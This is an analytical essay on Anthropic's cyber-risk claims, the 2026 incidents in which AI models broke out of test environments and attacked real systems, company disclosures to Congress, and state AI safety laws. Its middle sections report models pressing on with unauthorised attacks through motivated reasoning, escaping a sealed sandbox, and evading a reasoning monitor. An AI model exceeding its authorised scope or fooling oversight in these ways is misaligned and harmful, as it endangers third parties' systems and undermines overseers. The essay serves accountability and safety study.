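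OpenAI has been clearer about how it controls research by outsiders. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to propose projects. Each selected project would receive a grant of $25,000, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data about how people use OpenAI's products. The economists may design and analyse their studies independently, but must coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Reviewers can check accuracy and privacy against the data, but appropriate context is largely a matter of opinion. The terms don't identify the reviewers or let an economist publish over their objections. A right to publish after a fixed delay, with private data removed, would protect the economists whichever executive managed the programme.

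## Whether Anthropic overstated cyber risk in its 2025 espionage report and with its Mythos model

Several prominent people in the technology industry accuse Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that favour it. Two of its warnings about hacking are a good test of this accusation, because politicians quickly heard about them and outsiders then tried to check them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. In April 2026 it announced its Mythos model and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. British government testers confirmed a good deal of what Anthropic said about Mythos. The espionage report is harder to judge because Anthropic published little that anyone could check. Anthropic also made the attack sound more automated than its own investigator later did.

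### The accusation and Amodei's replies

In June 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said of Dario Amodei that "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, 2025). The next month Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he thought only he could build AI safely and so wanted to control the industry. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also quotes Nvidia's response, which accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anyone can download and run open-source or open-weight models.

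In October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, who then ran both Anthropic's policy work and its red team.

Amodei's reply a week later was easier to check than his answer to Huang. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and it has tens of thousands of startups as customers. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026)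 reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei told Baker Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then objected that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

After Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response to the espionage report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. The next spring, he called Mythos "BS from self-delusion" (TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*). This differs from his earlier accusation of a deliberate scheme, because people who delude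 themselves believe what they say.

Some Anthropic researchers seem to be sincerely afraid of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). But both men were talking about superintelligence, and someone who fears superintelligence can still exaggerate a report about hacking.

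Critics often fail to distinguish between the claims that Anthropic's findings are false, that it presents true findings to its own advantage, and that the policies it draws from its findings would benefit it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because whether a finding is accurate or exaggerated doesn't determine whether a law based on it is good or self-serving.

### What the espionage report claimed

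Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) came from the company's Threat Intelligence team. That team belonged to the safeguards organisation, which reported to technical leaders rather than to Clark. Any exaggeration in the report is therefore weak evidence against the combined role.

According to the report, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had misled Claude about the purpose of the work and used it against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale",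 and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The report also included facts that made Claude look less capable. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take.

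Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work depends heavily on what counts as work. Anthropic based it on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish a formula. If Claude worked for 90 hours and its operators supervised for 10, Claude's share would be 90 per cent. If people had also spent 200 hours building the software that directed Claude, and those hours were counted, Claude's share would be 30 per cent (90 of 300 hours).

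People did build such software, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of Threat Intelligence, called building it the hardest part of the operation in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that Claude waited for a person to review its results before it moved from scouting to testing for weaknesses. The operation, he said, was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That is still an alarming increase in what a few spies can do, but it is a more modest claim than saying the attack ran largely without human intervention.

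### What security researchers could check

Reports on hacking campaigns normally include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, named no victims and didn't identify the hacking tools. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. The Stack notes that a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included indicators in its report on a different group that it believed was using AI.

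Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Those organisations could check at least part of the story, but a senator or an independent researcher could not. There are reasons to keep some details secret during an investigation, but Klein said only that the company did not want to share them with the general public.

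The critics disagreed about what was wrong with the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the methods were all familiar and detectable with existing defences. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else does (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had sped up.

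These are good reasons for doubt, but they aren't evidence that the campaign didn't happen. A company inventing a frightening story might also have avoided one in which its own product helped foreign spies break into government agencies. So the claim that the finding was false has little support, although the details rest on Anthropic's word.

The evidence is better that Anthropic presented the finding to its advantage. The report's most striking phrases were about autonomy, and it put much less emphasis on the work of building the software than Klein's interview did. It ended by calling Claude's abilities "crucial for cyber defense" and urging security teams to experiment with AI, which is reasonable advice but also helps sell Claude. But the executive summary disclosed Claude's fabrications and the role of its human operators, so a careful reader could correct for much of the spin.

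### The request that Amodei testify

On November 26, 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify about the campaign at a December 17 hearing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The witness list in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) shows that Logan Graham, the head of the red team, appeared for Anthropic instead. Members focused on the espionage report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

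Graham's appearance illustrates one supposed benefit of putting testers in the policy department, since he could answer technical questions directly. But Klein would have been a more obvious witness, because the team Klein led had carried out the investigation and Graham's had not.

Other people had already simplified the story by then. Gizmodo's *Congress Calls Anthropic CEO to Testify About AI Cyberattack Allegedly From China* quotes a statement in which the committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, described "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement". After the hearing, the security trainer Rob Lee wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that there were about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had said the targets were in several countries. Anthropic isn't responsible for Lee's mistake, but Garbarino's summary was close to the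 company's own wording. If Anthropic had mentioned the human labour in the same sentence as the 80 to 90 per cent figure, politicians would have found it harder to leave out.

### British tests of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than a month after it moved the red team out of the policy department. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, many of them through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could prepare their defences.

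Outsiders could check this claim much better than the espionage report, because Anthropic let the British government's AI Security Institute test the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which required models to break into a system and retrieve a hidden code. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

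The other kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a whole company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

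The institute's test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than real targets. This resembles the over-generous test that a lab seeking a restriction would choose under Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. But the institute, which had no product to promote, chose the networks and stated their weaknesses. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests could also have understated Mythos's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit.

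Readers disagreed about what the evaluation meant. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought it supported Anthropic's claims. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos was as much of a threat as Anthropic said. Both views are defensible, because the institute confirmed that Mythos was a real advance but could not confirm the most alarming predictions about it. The institute also didn't count the flaws Mythos had found in real software, so its evaluation can't be used to confirm the figure of thousands.

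The security company Aisle questioned whether Mythos was special, claiming that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis that Anthropic had showcased. If Aisle is right, Anthropic overstated Mythos's lead over other models, but the danger would be more widespread than Anthropic suggested, because more people would have access to a capable model. However, reproducing the analysis of a known flaw can be easier than finding the flaw.

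Later tests mostly supported the claim of a large advance. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the same company network in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That rise is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, which the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

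In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change. The GPT-5.5 result matters because Anthropic had no part in building that model. The same progress makes the espionage report more plausible, since models clearly can carry out long attacks with little help, but it doesn't establish how much help the spies gave Claude in 2025.

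It is harder to tell whether Anthropic presented Mythos as dangerous for its own advantage. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is powerful advertising, but withholding it costs sales. By June the company had publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Two months may have been long enough to build safeguards, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic implied.

### Washington changes its mind

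The announcement had a large effect on American policy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in an administration that had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months. The White House ordered a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency to test the hacking abilities of the most capable models before release. Officials even considered compulsory licensing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said that Mythos had motivated her to back a draft federal law on AI safety.

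On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, because the Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the model's safeguards. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, though access later returned. If Anthropic had publicised Mythos to obtain rules that suited it, the plan backfired, because one of the first strict measures took its own product off the market. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had no such plan, since companies often misjudge what governments will do.

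### The model British testers did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Jones reported that it was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to the UK testing body. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

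Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites an unnamed official who told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model around the start of September. American officials may have finished testing Astra first, or they may have treated the two companies differently. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so the request is a likely but not certain explanation for its decision.

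On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep getting access to models before their release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Keeping Mythos 5.1 from the institute doesn't fit well with a strategy of exaggeration. The British results had been the best independent support for Anthropic's warnings, so a company trying to frighten officials should have welcomed more of them, unless the new model was less impressive than the company claimed. But the episode shows how easily an outside check can disappear. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer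 of the most advanced models. The US government's testers had already been told to pause their public reports, so when Mythos 5.1 launched, the public had little besides Anthropic's word on what it could do.

### Who would benefit from the rules

The exemption in SB 53 is good evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. A startup with $50 million in annual revenue doesn't have to comply, while Anthropic does. A company that mainly wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to propose exempting them, although large companies can still afford compliance more easily than a firm just above the threshold.

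The complaint about open-weight models is stronger. A revenue threshold doesn't protect a large company that gives its models away. It also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring developers to control how people use their models would hurt it more than Anthropic, which runs Claude on computers it controls. According to *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models in July 2026. Google and OpenAI signed it, although they compete with open-weight models too.

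LeCun went further, saying that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Refusing to sign a letter falls far short of lobbying for a ban. In August, Amodei told his critics he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Whether his rules would leave that room depends on their details.

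The critics have interests of their own. Anthropic campaigns to keep advanced American chips out of China, which would cost Nvidia sales, and LeCun's employer at the time had built its AI reputation on open models. Either side could still be right, the critics about Anthropic's interests and Anthropic about hacking.

Officials can accept what the tests found without accepting Anthropic's policies. After testing Mythos, the British institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. These measures don't require restricting open-weight models and wouldn't give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.

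## How Anthropic and OpenAI explained their agents' break-ins in 2026

Critics had accused Anthropic of scaring lawmakers about hacking, but in August 2026 it was accused of playing down a finding in a letter to Congress. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic told Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that a badly configured test was the cause and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. A week later it publicly blamed two faults in the models as well. Different people ran Anthropic's research and policy work by then, so the case is also evidence on whether separating the two keeps what a company tells lawmakers consistent with what its researchers find.

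### The first explanation

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. On July 30, it announced that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

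The testing firm Irregular built the simulated networks for these runs, and Claude's task was to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it wasn't. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it had broken into a real system.

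Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because the models had believed they were in a simulation. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model acts on aims or reasoning its developers did not intend. Anthropic added that the distinction was not perfectly sharp, and that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone fell "short of ideal behavior".

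Anthropic made this judgement in a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It also credited itself there with a "proactive review", although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review. Rivalry with OpenAI may therefore have influenced the wording before any legislator had asked a question.

### Casar's letters and Anthropic's reply

On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and 21 other House Democrats sent Dario Amodei a letter with 17 questions and asked him to release the logs. They also called for hearings and an investigation into "Anthropic's culpability" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) counted 51 signatories to this letter and a similar one to OpenAI.

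The weak point in Anthropic's explanation was its evidence for what the models believed. Anthropic thought they had believed they were in a simulation because they said so in their written reasoning. But its own researchers had earlier found that such reasoning often omits the factors that drive a model's behaviour. In one of their questions, Casar and his colleagues cited that research and asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' beliefs in some other way, such as rerunning them under changed conditions, and if not, why their written reasoning was enough.

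Anthropic replied to Casar on August 24 that the misconfiguration was the best explanation for the incidents, which it did not consider "evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later quoted that sentence in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list.

Casar (2026) treated the reply as Amodei's own. A press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), also attributed it to him. Neither identified who drafted it.

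In his second letter, on September 2, Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He thought the most notable omission was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. Anthropic had also mentioned follow-up experiments without giving many of their results. He asked for full answers by September 15.

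By then Anthropic had already changed its explanation, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It changed the explanation again later in September, when it published a long assessment of the models' behaviour.

| Date | Document | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic's disclosure | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" |
| August 10 | First letter from Casar and colleagues | "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification?" |
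| August 24 | Anthropic's reply | "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" |
| August 31 | Anthropic's post on alignment and security | "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues" |
| September 2 | Casar's second letter | "Your response was insufficient" |
| September | Anthropic's alignment assessment | "we believe Claude's behavior reflects two forms of misalignment" |

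### What Anthropic knew when it replied

Anthropic's researchers had started their work by August 24 but had not finished it. Casar's second letter refers to experiments, described in the reply, that reran the models and tested their beliefs. The public documents don't show when the researchers decided that misalignment was part of the cause, but several facts suggest that the misconfiguration already looked like an incomplete explanation.

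Anthropic's August 31 post identified two faults: motivated reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had described both in earlier system cards.

Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported an incident on August 4. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what the model did. Casar and his colleagues had described this incident in their first letter, so Anthropic was replying to people who knew about it. Strictly, though, Anthropic's sentence about misconfiguration concerned only the three incidents it had found itself.

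The August 31 post also contained a lot of research that Anthropic can hardly have started after August 24. Its researchers had deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic suspected that similar flaws in its normal training had contributed to the real incidents. It had found such flaws in the spring, when it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises.

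Even so, the company called its investigation preliminary on August 31. It had not yet established to what extent the models understood that they were on the real internet, or whether they knowingly ignored the signs. The post did not mention the letter to Casar, so someone who had read only the letter would not have learned that the explanation had changed.

### What the September experiments found

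The September assessment tested the claim that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were simulated. Researchers took each piece of information Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it, out of context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of these items to be signs of a real system. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but mostly didn't while pursuing the task.

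The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to its attack, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, the model should then have attacked less often, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before.

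Mythos 5's belief about whether the system was real did affect its behaviour when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about which systems were in scope also worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

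In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the internal research model had stopped on its own. But the model continued its attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic now thought it might have stopped the first time only by luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those models described the environment as simulated before acting, this time correctly, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

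Anthropic corrected its July account, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said. Casar and his colleagues had raised the same objection on August 10, using only Anthropic's published research.

Read literally, the sentence in the reply to Casar is still defensible, because the researchers found no sign that any model had "misaligned goals", in the sense of goals beyond its assigned task. But the sentence left out the misaligned reasoning and recklessness they did find. A legislator would probably have taken it to mean that nothing was wrong with the models, which would make it a case of spin, like the wording of some drug trial reports.

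Anthropic had also assured Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three incidents. He objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. In September, Anthropic reported that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, which supports the assurance. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic published the transcript of that run with its assessment. In July, it had promised to release the transcript within a week.

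### Advocacy or an unfinished investigation

The best argument for an innocent explanation is that the reply repeated a judgement Anthropic had already published. Whoever drafted it could have reworded the sentence about operational failure in the July announcement. The investigation was moving quickly, and Anthropic later said that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its first analysis.

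But an unfinished investigation is a reason to express doubt, and Anthropic's reply to Casar expressed less doubt than the July announcement, replacing "closer to" with "best understood as". If the researchers were still testing what the models believed, Anthropic could have told Casar that it didn't yet know. Ethan Perez, a senior researcher at the company, reportedly said afterwards that the letter was a mistake and did not reflect Anthropic's best understanding. If so, at least some of its researchers disagreed with what it told Congress, although Perez's remark doesn't establish when they began to disagree.

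Another test is whether the errors favoured the company. Honest mistakes should go both ways, and most of the corrections made Anthropic look worse. The number of incidents rose from three to four, and the date of the earliest moved back from April to January. These two corrections reveal little about motive, since a longer search can only add incidents. The corrections about the models' beliefs and the internal model's restraint are more informative, and both went against Anthropic. One later finding was more favourable. In August the company suspected that flawed training exercises had contributed to the incidents, but in September it found that biased reasoning had not become more common during training. Overall, the original errors leaned slightly in the company's favour, but the sample is very small.

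Anthropic's policy goals make its reply to Congress harder to explain, because admitting misalignment would have helped its case for a coordinated industry slowdown. Anthropic used the incidents to support that case in both the August 31 post and the September assessment. Describing the cause as a misconfiguration was more useful for defending the company against an investigation into its culpability, because it implied an easy fix and shared the blame with a contractor. If advocacy did shape the wording, the aim was probably to protect Anthropic rather than to promote the rules it favoured. Any company under investigation has that motive, regardless of who its researchers report to.

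On balance, the unfinished investigation explains why Anthropic had no complete answer on August 24, but not why the answer it gave was so confident. Pressure to protect the company could plausibly explain the confidence, and so could poor communication between departments. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's federal affairs team had its own leader, Anthony Cimino. People outside the research teams may not have known how far the researchers' views had moved. Drafts of the letter, with names and dates, could settle the question.

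If poor communication caused the contradiction, that would be an argument for a combined role, since an executive in charge of both safety research and policy advocacy would probably have heard about the experiments before the letter went out. But the same executive could have softened the August 31 post to match the letter. Outsiders noticed the contradiction because the company published two incompatible accounts a week apart, which may be more likely when the departments are separate.

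Amodei addressed the letter in a public reply to Calvin in October, writing that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic". According to Mowshowitz's summary, he agreed that the letter was one of the things that "could have been handled better" and took responsibility for it, but seemed to think that a company should expect to make some errors of this kind. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict filters on biology questions. His concession is consistent with either explanation, that the letter went out too early or that lobbyists had softened it.

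### OpenAI's account of its own incident

OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment, so the company could not blame an open connection. It published a full technical report on August 26, two days after Anthropic's reply to Casar. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in the report that an internal team had noticed the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated its significance. OpenAI disclosed the incident nearly two months later. It also reported that it had quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and was holding back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards.

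The admission about late May is evidence against a simple cover-up, since a company that wanted only to protect itself would have preferred to leave it out. But the company might have expected the fact to emerge anyway. Delaying a large training run is stronger evidence, because the company gave up money and time to do it. Anthropic took comparable steps on a smaller scale, pausing its hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises.

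Rep. Greg Casar also criticized OpenAI. In a letter his office quoted, he wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of its investigation, and that it too had withheld its logs. Yet he asked Anthropic to publish a report "of comparable depth" to OpenAI's. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before July 23, a question that OpenAI's admission had made more pressing. Anthropic had stated in July that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until that month. That leaves open whether someone had seen strange traffic without understanding the cause, as had happened at OpenAI.

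Each company's disclosures also acted as a check on the other. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had reported one, and later used the published details of that incident to build tests for its own models. Casar pointed out that Anthropic gave no indication in its reply that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### What METR saw that the public did not

The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic's staff were gathering records for METR, so METR helped to correct Anthropic's account before it had reviewed anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic relied on one of its models to judge the conduct of its other models, which is a reason to want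 an outside check on the search.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who were free to share confidential information. METR had much more access than Casar did, but the agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and extending it required Anthropic's consent as well as METR's.

METR had also been examining Anthropic's broader claims about risk. Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, ten days before its reply to Casar. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period to July 15 and was less favourable than the company's own assessment in February. So Anthropic was willing to publish a worse safety assessment of itself that month. The reporting period ended about a week before the company discovered the break-ins.

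METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

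The reason for a low risk rating matters a great deal to legislators. If good safeguards keep the risk low, legislators could require other companies to adopt them. If the models are too weak to do much damage, the rating could be out of date as soon as the company trains a stronger one.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but there is also a legitimate reason to withhold such examples, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help people, or future models, evade it. Whatever the motive, people who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. METR could correct for this without publishing the examples by telling readers in which direction the examples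 had changed its view.

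## From company safety frameworks to proposed laws

Legislators have drawn on AI labs' test results and have also adopted the labs' own rules for acting on them. Three states now require large developers to have such rules. If safety research has influenced advocacy anywhere, it is probably here. That influence is a distortion if a company favours a law mainly because its researchers already work that way, rather than because of what they found.

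### From a company policy to state law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set tests to show when a model had reached the next level. If the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind.

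California's legislature first tried to go much further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The next year, Anthropic offered legislators a milder template, under which the largest developers would disclose their safety practices. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

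*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European rules, the Seoul promises and Anthropic's template. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The bills differ more on outside checks and emergency powers.

| Bill | Outcome | Outside audit | Ability to shut a model down | Deadline for reporting incidents |
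|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Required | Required | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Optional, as in California | Not required | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Required | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

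Illinois's audits will be annual and start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bullock thinks they will be weak, because the AI company chooses and pays its auditor and the law says only that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write stricter rules.

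In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law. Bullock found that it took some of its transparency clauses almost word for word from SB 53.

The states copied the requirement to have a framework but left most of its content to the companies, so a developer that promises little has few commitments to keep. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms.

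### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS concludes that the bills closest to industry practice became law, while the strictest ones won little support. That could mean that the labs had the only model anyone had tried, or that they set the limits of what legislators could propose.

The first explanation is plausible for the frameworks themselves. In 2023 few people outside the labs had tested a model for dangerous abilities, so a legislator who wanted a workable rule had little else to copy. SB 1047 may also have failed on its merits. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

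The history of outside audits fits the second explanation better. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The RAISE Act also had one at first, but legislators removed it after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and they removed the bill's whistleblower protections too. Nobody had tried these measures and found that they didn't work. CSIS says such clauses are fragile when industry opposes them, but it doesn't identify which companies objected to which clause.

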